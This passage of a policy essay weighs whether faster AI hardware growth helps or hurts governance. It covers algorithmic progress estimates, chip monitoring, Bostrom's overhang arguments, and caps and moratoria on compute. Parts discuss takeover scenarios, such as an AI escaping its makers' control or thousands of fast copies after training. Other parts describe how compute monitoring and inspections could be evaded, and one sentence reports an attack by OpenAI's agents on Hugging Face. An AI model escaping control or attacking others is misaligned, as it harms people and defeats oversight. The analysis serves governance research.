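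*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the compute used to train two models. DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million on the better H100s. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

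This shows that a capable team can get close to the frontier with far fewer chips than its rivals. It is weaker evidence that the shortage made the team efficient. The famous $5.6 million figure equals 2.788 million chip-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour, so it probably covers one training run and leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek also looks unusually good next to Llama 3.1-405B, because some researchers think Llama's makers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Running costs depend on a model's size and the price of electricity as well as on the quality of its algorithms.

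Many of DeepSeek's methods also came from others. One of the most important was the mixture of experts, which divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Sanderson and colleagues trace the idea to 1991 and an early version for language models to 2017. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, five of which DeepSeek developed. Barnett thinks that share is inflated because developers prefer to cite their own work.

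Before DeepSeek became famous, a participant in an online discussion of compute limits made a more careful case for the effect of scarcity. Developers who expect twice as much compute next year look for methods that make good use of it. If they expected no more compute for the foreseeable future, they would look for different methods, and might find fundamentally more efficient ones. Some of these would probably work at large scale too, creating an "efficiency overhang" that developers could exploit as soon as compute became available again. The participant cited low-precision arithmetic as something well-supplied labs had been slow to adopt, and DeepSeek later trained V3 partly in 8-bit precision.

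Another participant asked why labs would be making less algorithmic progress than they could, since even a company with plenty of chips can use efficiency gains to get a better model from the same hardware. The first participant answered that labs pay researchers for modest improvements that are likely to work, and neglect large ones that will probably fail. But they conceded that the easiest gains under a compute limit would come from methods that do not scale, and that a limit would still cause some delay because researchers cannot change direction immediately.

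DeepSeek's record does not settle this, because nobody can observe how the company would have done with all the H100s it wanted. Its chief executive would evidently have preferred to have them.

### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of algorithmic progress determines how soon a project that now needs a huge data centre could run in a small one. Many estimates fall between 3× and 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three in that range, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of AI prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6×.

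Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at a higher figure. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks, and assume that

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the return on extra compute and b the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, whose members share methods and data but differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families give quite different values of k, however, and the range of estimates runs from 1× to 50×.

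Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of these gains nearly tenfold, and that most of the gains may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic" a misnomer. Whether the gains come from data or algorithms makes little difference to the spread of capabilities if datasets leak as easily as methods do.

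For hidden projects, the most relevant estimate is of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. That minimum fell 16× or 60× a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. The overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. As a check, the post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute.

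Catching up can be faster than leading because followers know the goal is attainable and can train on the leader's output. Some of the measured progress may also be illusory. Readers objected that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. One of the sharpest critics still agreed that 3× a year was too low an estimate for catch-up.

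At these rates, dangerous AI would not stay easy to detect for long. Suppose it takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today. Satellites start to miss data centres with fewer than 10,000. Dangerous AI would fit on that many in 2.1 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, in 1.3 years at 6× and in about nine months at 20×. Slowing algorithmic progress from 3× to 2.5× a year would add only five months.

### Efficiency that depends on compute

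More hardware may not slow algorithmic progress. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that more compute lets them run more experiments. On this view, abundant compute makes algorithms more efficient sooner.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the idea into a model. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments, they assume that

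dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, with both rates on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency now rises by an estimated factor of about 3.5 a year, which would fall to 1.9 if compute grew at half its current rate. In this model, the project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents would then take 3.7 years instead of 1.8 to need only 10,000, which would keep AI governable for longer.

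Whitfill and colleagues call their central assumption contestable. It leaves out the work of researchers, human or AI, and so rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Their experiments with Llama and Qwen test a different part of their model, the relation between training compute and capability. When they add researchers to the model in an appendix, compute drives only part of algorithmic progress.

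*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence that efficiency depends on compute. An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. They found much of the rest by comparing models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, when training uses more compute. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the advantage is about 350-fold. Together with a better rule for dividing compute between model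 size and data, the transformer accounts for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If so, developers with little compute have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline figures. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. They conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because developers would struggle to discover and use such methods.

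This weakens the claim that scarce compute leads to more efficient methods, but it gives little protection against large hidden projects. Ten thousand H100s, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations if they ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days. That is more than 2,000 times the figure that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, so whoever ran such a cluster could use methods that only work well at scale. The study also extrapolates far beyond its largest models, which had 29 million parameters, and it omits reasoning training and most improvements in data.

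Barnett, who also works at MIRI, finds that many algorithmic innovations need little compute. He estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. His estimates count only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale. Compute requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s in 2028.

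These findings are compatible if some methods depend on scale and others do not. Sanderson and colleagues tested both kinds on small language models. Methods they expected to help at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Methods they expected to need more compute made the smallest models worse, but this disadvantage disappeared as the models grew. A shortage of chips would hold back the second kind more than the first. Barnett adds that a shortage might steer researchers towards innovations suited to small systems, which is the outcome that worries advocates of abundant compute.

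They also have to show that plentiful compute makes developers neglect efficiency, and none of these studies finds that. The largest training runs have grown rapidly since 2020, and by most estimates algorithms have improved several-fold a year over much of the same period.

### Old chips in a growing stock

Fast growth might also help governance by replacing chips that governments cannot monitor. This turnover argument is also a reconstruction. Engineers have proposed chips that verify their own location, count their operations or stop working without a valid licence. If all new chips have such features and old ones lack them, then the faster the total stock grows, the sooner the old chips become a small part of it.

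If installed compute grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any chips, chips more than two years old make up 1/g² of the total. That share is 16% if compute grows 2.5× a year and 59% if it grows 1.3× a year.

A small unmonitored share of compute is reassuring if the main danger is that a hidden project could overpower everyone else. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software weaknesses before attackers with weaker models do. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. If one hidden project is enough to cause a catastrophe, the absolute amount of unmonitored compute matters more than its share.

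Adding new chips does not reduce the number of old ones, which will be the same two years after the features arrive whether the total stock has grown 2.5× or 1.3× a year. Better algorithms will also make the old chips more dangerous. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the old chips will be able to do as much after two years as nine times as many could at the start. If algorithms improve 20× a year, the figure is 400 times as many. Some old chips will fail or go out of use, but owners who replace theirs early may sell them to buyers who are harder to trace.

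The order of events matters too. Suppose that the features are still two years away, and call today's installed compute 100 units.

| Growth of installed compute | Unmonitored compute when the features arrive | Its share of the total two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 625 units | 16% |
| 1.3× a year | 169 units | 59% |

Fast growth makes unmonitored compute a smaller share of the total but leaves 3.7 times as much of it. Anyone who accepts the turnover argument should therefore want the monitoring features in place before the growth happens.

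Governments may not need to wait for old chips to be replaced at sites they already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten describe inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic, some of which might work on chips with no built-in security. Undeclared chips are a harder problem, and making more new chips does not help inspectors find them.

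## Against acceleration: earlier, less understood and more widely available AI

Nine years before OpenAI argued for starting early, Nick Bostrom tentatively concluded in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that people should not celebrate advances in computer hardware. Later opponents of acceleration have mostly developed one or another of his reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

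Bostrom considered the question from two perspectives. From the impersonal perspective, a life counts the same whenever somebody lives it, so most of the loss from human extinction would be the lives of future generations. From the person-affecting perspective, a policy is good if it benefits people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. His answer comes from the impersonal perspective, and he thought the person-affecting one favoured speed.

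Bostrom also distinguished "state risks", which build up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from "step risks", which come with a transition. The chance of an asteroid strike is a state risk. A step risk may depend much more on preparation than on speed, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom thought that creating superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be a step risk, at least if takeoff is fast. He judged the state risks of his time to be low, and thought that an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, would be very unlikely if technology stood still for a decade. A decade's delay would therefore add little risk and give people time to prepare.

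### How hardware changes the transition

Faster computers make machine intelligence easier to create, so it arrives sooner. That leaves less time to work out how to align a superintelligence, which Bostrom called the control problem, and less time for civilisation to mature.

Enough computing power could also let less capable programmers produce a "seed AI", an early system able to improve itself. They might use genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, test them and discard the failures, rather than methods that require deep understanding. Bostrom thought that systems made by brute force might be harder to control than ones designed on clear principles.

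His argument about takeoff depends on programmers' time. When chips improve quickly, programmers spend fewer working hours on computers of any given power before stronger ones replace them, so they are less likely to find a successful approach on the weakest hardware that could run it. Suppose they find the approach ten years after such hardware first appears. If computing power grows 1.4× a year, they will then have 29 times as much as they need, and if it grows 1.6× a year, 110 times as much. This surplus is a hardware overhang in Bostrom's original sense. Faster chips might also shorten the search, but in this example they would have to cut it to about seven years to keep the overhang no larger than it would be with slower growth.

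The overhang could make a takeoff faster, giving people less opportunity to respond while it is happening. An AI trying to escape its makers' control would need to capture fewer processors, because each would be more powerful. Small projects would also become more competitive, since the ability to buy more computers would matter less. Bostrom counted this as a danger because he assumed that large projects are more likely to solve the control problem and to have acceptable aims.

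He set one benefit against these harms. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that a single project gets far enough ahead to form a "singleton", one power that makes the world's most important decisions. A singleton could end wars and technology races. If the world would otherwise fail badly at coordination after the transition, people might reasonably accept a more dangerous transition to get a singleton.

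Bostrom concluded that "faster progress in computing hardware is undesirable from the impersonal evaluative standpoint". He added that extreme danger from other sources, or from failures of coordination after the transition, could reverse this conclusion. He doubted that anyone could do much about the speed of hardware progress, and advised people to work on other things. But he thought it worth knowing whether faster or slower progress was better, in case somebody later found a way to influence it.

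The same chapter describes an argument that closely resembles the case for short timelines and a slow takeoff, which Bostrom found in Eric Drexler's writings on molecular nanotechnology. Its premises are that a technology is dangerous, that people will need a long time to prepare for it, and that they will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins early would take longer to succeed because researchers would start with poorer tools, so society would get more years of serious preparation. The conclusion is that the effort should begin at once. Bostrom described this argument without endorsing it. It relies on predicting how other people will misjudge the danger, and he warned that public debate is hard to predict and that attempts to outwit the public damage trust. The argument also has little left to recommend for AI, because the large research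 effort exists and governments already take the technology seriously.

### Other dangers and people now alive

An online reading group discussed this part of Bostrom's book in March 2015. Its post, *Superintelligence 27*, includes two replies from Kenzi Amodei, who still thought Bostrom was probably right that advances in hardware are not a reason to celebrate.

Her first reply concerns the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of an alien civilisation. At least one step between the formation of a star and the colonisation of much of space must therefore be extremely hard. Humanity may already have passed that step, but on one account of how to reason from our own existence, it more likely lies ahead, in which case something will probably stop us. Hostile superintelligence is unlikely to be what stops us, because it would presumably spread through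 space and be as visible as the civilisation that made it. So the argument suggests that we should worry less about AI and more about other things that might destroy us first, which makes faster AI progress look better.

A short calculation shows how large those other dangers would have to be. Let h be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, T the number of years until superintelligence arrives, and R the risk of the transition itself. Then

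chance of a good outcome = (1 − h)^T × (1 − R)

Suppose R is 20% today and another year of preparation would reduce it to 19%. Waiting is better unless h exceeds about 1.2% a year, or roughly 12% a decade. Bostrom's estimate of h was far below that. The Great Filter argument would have to raise the estimate a great deal to justify acceleration, and readers of the post gave reasons to doubt that it can. One pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising the universe, which would make AI a possible filter after all. Another thought that the known risks, even added together, are not nearly deadly enough to explain the silence, and took this as evidence that the filter is behind us. A third accepted much of the argument but wanted to speed up self-replicating space robots instead. It is not obvious why faster chips would be the way to get past an unknown filter.

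Amodei's other reply concerns the benefits of hardware outside AI. Bostrom acknowledged that cheap computers had given the world the internet, and with it much of the research on AI risk, but thought existing hardware was already good enough for many tools that help people communicate and deliberate. She objected that people could have made the same mistake about machines in the 1800s or computers in the 1960s. If a trend has kept producing benefits nobody could predict, we can hardly tell that it has finished. This is a fair reason not to dismiss unforeseen benefits, but it doesn't show how large they are. Much of what better hardware has made possible since 2015 is AI itself, whose dangers are the reason for the dispute.

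Bostrom himself made the most serious case for speed. Almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless technology changes that, and a superintelligence that went well could probably extend their lives indefinitely. He wrote that faster hardware progress therefore seems desirable from the person-affecting perspective, even if it adds to existential risk. However, *Superintelligence 27* notes that once people have a reasonable chance of very long lives through some other technology, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should be more careful about trading safety for speed.

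In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Using formal models, he finds that existing people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. But for many settings of the models, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he describes in the abstract as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

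The formula above shows roughly why. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If h is 0.1% a year and R is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile from the impersonal perspective if it lowers R by more than 0.08 percentage points. To give people alive today a better chance of reaching a good outcome, it has to lower R by about 0.7 points. The person-affecting perspective therefore requires over eight times as much safety progress for each year of delay. Years of slow safety progress would not meet that requirement, but a short pause could if researchers learned quickly from an AGI they could study. More hardware helps the leader reach AGI quickly, but it also makes the pause harder to sustain, because rivals can sooner afford to build what the leader is holding back.

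Bostrom does not present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a complete answer. When he posted it online, he explained that he had left the impersonal perspective for later work and that other important factors would also affect the best date. A reader objected in the online discussion that people want happy lives for their children and do not want the world to end. The reply was that concern for one's children does favour later dates, but concern for one's parents favours earlier ones. Häggström is much more critical in *Full speed ahead*. At 58, he has a personal stake in the longer life that Bostrom describes, but he expects the race to superintelligence to threaten his chance of reaching 65, and he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

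The strength of the person-affecting case therefore depends on how much the lives of future people count morally and on how quickly research makes the transition safer. If research makes it safer quickly, even someone who cares only about people now alive should want to wait. A safety advocate whose main concern is the loss of humanity's whole future has much less reason to accept the trade.

### When large training runs produce the leading systems

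In 2014 it was reasonable to think that a small team might have the decisive insight at any moment. The leading systems of 2026 come from huge training runs, which affects some of Bostrom's premises more than others.

More hardware still brings AI sooner, and the evidence for this is stronger than it was, because training compute is one of the main things that make models more capable. The worry that more hardware would let developers build AI by brute force, without understanding it, has largely come true, since they train models instead of writing out how they should think, and nobody fully understands the result. But this worry is now a weaker objection to adding chips, because slower hardware growth would not by itself send developers back to methods they understand. It would give researchers longer to study the models they have, which makes this objection part of the objection that AI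 would arrive too soon.

Small projects are no longer likely to build the first dangerous system, since only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs. But small projects can follow the leaders, and both cheaper chips and the rapid fall in the compute that followers need make this easier. The argument that this is worse than leaving AI to the largest companies depends on Bostrom's assumption that big projects are more careful. Hadshar and Lintz made a similar assumption about the leaders of 2023. The assumption is less convincing if the leading companies are racing one another.

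Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, so governments have obvious places to intervene in hardware progress, which Bostrom doubted anyone could influence. His conclusion about whether faster or slower progress is better has therefore become more useful.

Bostrom's argument about programmers' time fits the new situation worst. Companies put new chips to work quickly, and a model may appear soon after somebody can afford the compute it needs. That leaves little time for unused hardware to accumulate while researchers look for an idea. Advocates of acceleration could reasonably say that large training runs have removed the overhang Bostrom feared, although the chips become available again when training ends.

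### What happens after a training run

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make that point in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe the case for racing as a hope that the smartest AIs will always need a large part of the world's computing hardware to run, so no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them.

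Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training an AI may need far more hardware than running it. If so, developers will have enough chips to run many copies as soon as training ends, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-4, even if training used every available chip. More hardware worsens the problem if it makes the first dangerous system larger, because on the same estimates, tripling a model's size also triples the number of copies that its training chips can run.

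Yudkowsky and Soares also expect intelligence to have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual for the creatures living through it but quick by the standards of evolution, and other animals could not meaningfully adapt. Similarly, an AI that at first needs a large share of the world's compute might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs. Before long there could be a thousand AIs, each smarter than any human and thinking thousands of times faster. To show how much room there is for improvement, they compare a modern data centre, which uses about as much electricity as a small city, with a human being, who uses about as much as a large light bulb.

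The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a data centre can run many copies of a model at once. The history of apes shows that a small change in ability can have enormous consequences, but it doesn't show where AI has such a threshold or whether spending early would move it. The possibility of such a threshold still matters for the slow-takeoff argument, because an advocate might make the years before it more gradual without gaining any extra time after it, when people would need it most.

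Their last objection would apply even without thresholds. They do not think that confronting humanity with ever smarter AIs as fast as possible will teach anyone to build safe ones. Developers grow AIs rather than craft them, and nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intend. They add that some steps in alignment research have to wait for the results of others, so more researchers cannot fully make up for lost years. Yudkowsky and Soares call the opposite view "practically a non sequitur". That is too harsh, because Hadshar and Lintz did give a reason for it, namely that each generation of models might help to align the next. But this is only a plan, and if it fails, hurrying will have used up time that other approaches needed.

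Yudkowsky and Soares also treat Altman's later plan for vast chip production as proof that his 2023 argument was an excuse. The plan is some evidence about his motives, but it doesn't show whether the argument is correct, and they themselves say that most such arguments fail on their merits.

### Small accelerations and the burden of proof

In early 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which is about researchers who make AI more capable while trying to make it safer. The "capability overhang" it discusses is not a hardware overhang but the things existing models could do if somebody worked out how to get them to. Much of its reasoning would still apply equally to a campaign for more compute.

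Conjecture disputes the claim that speeding up progress does little harm if others would soon have done the same work. It argues that small gains compound, so a slight improvement now can bring catastrophe significantly closer. It also disputes the claim that developers should draw out every ability of today's models so that nobody is surprised later, because it thinks this amounts to discovering new capabilities faster. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A small circle of users knew the trick for several years before it became widely known, and labs then began training models to do it. Conjecture thinks the delay slowed progress considerably. It also likens each advance to rolling a die increasingly weighted against us, because we have no theory for determining which capabilities are safe.

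A reader who had worked on alignment at DeepMind objected to the claim about compounding. If capability C grows in proportion to its present level, so that dC/dt = kC, a discovery that multiplies C by m brings every later milestone forward by ln(m)/k, no matter when the discovery happens. If capability doubles each year, a 10% gain brings dangerous AI about seven weeks closer, whether it is ten years away or two. The "small" gain in Conjecture's graph looked important because it amounted to a third to a half of the remaining time.

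Another reader suggested that the claim might hold if growth is hyperbolic, and it does in the simplest hyperbolic model, dC/dt = kC². In that model, growth speeds up so much that C becomes infinite on a definite date. A 10% gain in C cuts the time left until that date by one-eleventh, which is about eleven months if ten years remain but only about two months if two years remain. Early gains therefore matter more if AI research is likely to speed itself up in this way.

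Installing 10% more chips once is like the single gain the critic described, but raising the rate at which chips improve has an effect that accumulates even under ordinary exponential growth. A milestone at 1,000 times today's level takes ten years to reach at 2× a year and 8.8 years at 2.2×. Conjecture's warning therefore applies better to faster chip improvement than to much of the research Conjecture had in mind.

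The second reader also said that closing an overhang is clearly good if two conditions hold. It must be almost certain that somebody will close it eventually, and closing it early must not affect anything that happens afterwards. For instance, impressive results must not lead anyone to spend more money, and extra time to experiment must not lead anyone to new methods. These conditions would be hard for compute campaigns to meet, since the campaigns work by attracting money and giving researchers more compute to experiment with.

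Conjecture concludes that arguments for acceleration should meet a very high standard of proof. Progress in capabilities brings investment, jobs and academic prestige, so people will find persuasive reasons for it whether or not those reasons are good. One group can also accelerate without anyone else's agreement. The DeepMind reader replied that alignment researchers face different incentives. Many feel uncomfortable about contributing to a possible catastrophe, and their colleagues admire safety work, so their community had put far more effort into arguments for caution. The reader also wanted people to defend claims about benefits and drawbacks rather than argue about burdens of proof.

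That is a good rule for discussion, but a decision still needs a default. An advocate who holds off can usually push for compute later, but one who pushes by mistake cannot recover the lost years. The argument that the growth will happen anyway does not help the case for pushing, because if others will build the chips regardless, a push has little effect, good or bad. Bostrom observed that scientists often use this argument against funding cuts and almost never against increases.

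### Losing the ability to restrain AI

The objections so far concern what happens if AI development continues. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain it if they later decided they had to. He considers an agreement under which states ban training above a certain amount of compute, bring all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the limit. People could keep using existing models.

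The plan works only if governments act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett counts models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor as catastrophically dangerous too. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit on thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, though running one would need some more memory. Deleting the model would not reassure rival states, because developers make many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone.

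Satellites may be able to detect large training runs, but the resulting models can run in places that satellites would miss. Governments therefore lose the advantage of visibility once training ends or somebody steals a copy of the model. This is a strong reply to the claim that compute-hungry AI is easier to govern.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The table shows the ones most closely related to compute, and its last column adds the probable effect of faster hardware growth.

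| Development | Barnett's rating | Probable effect of faster hardware growth |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips spread too widely to track | Difficult to reverse | More chips in more hands, unless sales stay concentrated |
| Governments cannot track new chip production | Difficult to reverse | More likely if new manufacturers enter the market |
| Developers can train across many small clusters | Difficult to reverse | More small clusters available to link together |
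| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible to reverse | Probably faster, because researchers can run more experiments |
| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible to reverse | Happens sooner |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult to reverse | Happens sooner, with more money invested in continued progress |

He is concerned about the number of untracked chips as well as their share of the total, which is another reason not to rely on fast growth to reduce the old chips' share. Most AI computing power is in a relatively small number of large data centres, but smugglers and lawful sellers are both spreading chips more widely, and the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Governments that expect a ban might hoard chips.

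Barnett cannot say how many untracked chips would be too many, and he thinks nobody can. Governments may get no warning before it is too late, so he advises them to act early. An opponent could object that a danger without a measurable threshold can justify restrictions at any time. But the measures Barnett recommends would impose a fairly small burden. He wants governments to trace existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chipmaking concentrated and learn more about what AI companies are building. He also wants them to limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

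None of this requires slower hardware growth, and some kinds of growth would do much less damage than others. Subsidising chip factories in many countries and selling the chips to anyone would undermine most of what Barnett wants to preserve. Putting every new chip into a few monitored data centres would leave tracking largely intact, but it would still bring forward the first catastrophically dangerous model, so governments would have to act sooner.

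## For slowing hardware: construction moratoria, compute caps and halting chip production

The measures Barnett recommends would keep restraint possible later without slowing anything now. Many campaigners in 2026 want more than that. Some want a moratorium on data centre construction, some want to cap the compute developers may use in training runs, and one group of researchers wants the industry to stop making chips that can train frontier models. Whatever a policy leaves unrestricted can keep growing, and developers could put it to use as soon as the policy ends.

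### Stopping data centres

A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which opposes the bill. The sponsors say they want to stop a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. Without the export ban, companies could install the same chips abroad.

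State measures are narrower, because a state can refuse permits only on its own territory and a company it turns away can build in the next state. New York's moratorium also lasts just one year. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott in November after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on data-centre construction, according to *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, also called for a moratorium and won re-election. Voters across the country decided 41 ballot measures related to data centres, and 40 went against the industry.

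David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who runs a non-profit that warns about AI, thinks the voters want a pause on AI itself, and disputes the usual explanation that they were objecting to power bills and nearby server farms. He cites polls in which Americans of all parties favoured a pause, and says most would even support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. The polls are better evidence for his view than the ballots, because people worried about electricity bills and people worried about extinction would vote the same way on a data centre.

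The writer Jasmine Sun, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, describes how opponents of data centres and AI safety advocates came together late. In mid-August people were already angry about data centres, but the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had not yet become a major public issue. Many on the left had also distrusted safety advocates, whom they saw as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the AI companies. Because opposition to data centres was strong before most of the public was thinking about catastrophe, safety advocates who rely on it could lose many of their allies if utilities found a way to protect households from higher bills.

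Moratoria also work slowly. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a one-year halt that spared projects already under way would have little effect on installed compute for about two years. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues more broadly that policies on chip factories and energy matter over the next decade, not before 2028, so if takeoff is fast, the location of the chips is already settled.

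During a construction moratorium, owners could still replace the chips in existing data centers. If a new generation delivers twice as much compute for the same power, a site can double its compute without any construction, unless the law also covers upgrades. Chipmakers could also keep producing chips that nobody has room to run. If buyers stored those chips, they would create a hardware overhang that they could put to use once the moratorium ended. The overhang would be smaller if they cancelled their orders instead.

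Sanders has also called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a second bill, which would ban superintelligence. Tech Times' *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded by asking what a pause would be for, and argued that it could make an AI takeover more likely. This could happen, for example, if an overhang builds up during the pause.

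### Capping training runs

A 2023 proposal would slow training without stopping it by limiting growth in the compute used for the largest training run to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. That is about 1.6× a year, or tenfold every five years. Compute for the largest runs has grown 5× a year since 2020.

The cap would not limit improvements to algorithms. If algorithms improve 3× a year with or without it, effective compute would grow 4.8× a year under the cap instead of 15×. On a logarithmic scale, that is 58% of the uncapped speed, so a milestone that would take five years without the cap would take nearly nine with it. The delay would be longer if smaller training runs also slowed algorithmic progress.

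The usual objection to pausing frontier AI is that hardware would keep improving during the pause. A reader of AI Impacts observed that many technologies do not build up an overhang during a pause because their main bottleneck is research on the technology itself. For AI the bottleneck might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper even during a pause. If a cap on training compute rises more slowly than chips improve, the largest permitted run costs less every year. More organisations can then afford to break the rules, and developers who obey them build up capacity they are not allowed to use for training.

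At recent rates, though, a cap that grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (about 1.58×) would rise slightly faster than chips improve. The price of a unit of compute falls about 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so compute per dollar rises about 1.43×. Epoch AI estimates 1.49×, at which rate the largest permitted run would cost about 6% more each year. The objection would apply if chips began to improve faster than the cap rose. If they improved 2× a year, for example, the largest permitted run would cost less than a third as much after five years.

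Even at current rates, the cap could leave a large overhang because companies buy more chips every year as well as better ones. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5× a year while the largest permitted run grows 1.6×, the ratio between them increases nearly tenfold in five years. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using compute freed by such limits mainly to serve customers with existing models or do safety research. Revenue from customers would then pay for more chips, and developers could move some of them to training when the cap ended. Raising the cap gradually would avoid a sudden jump if governments stuck to the schedule.

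MIRI proposes a stricter limit as part of an international agreement led by the United States and China. Like the agreement Barnett considers, this one would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, restrict dangerous research and track chips. MIRI wants it to last until people know how to develop superintelligence safely, which may take decades.

Without restrictions on research, better algorithms would let developers do more each year with the permitted compute, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. But research is much harder to police than large clusters.

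*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might do this if they had located the vast majority of AI chips. They could check that monitored chips were running existing models and not training new ones, and review training data for prohibited improvements. But a permitted model may itself be able to do prohibited research, so inspectors would also need to know what people were using it for. Running such a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. They could not rule out research in a secret data centre.

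*Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer enforce the rule on training runs. Better algorithms shrink dangerous training runs toward that size each year. Restricting the chip supply would make it harder to assemble the hardware for a run of any given size, but would not remove the problem.

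### Chips that cannot train

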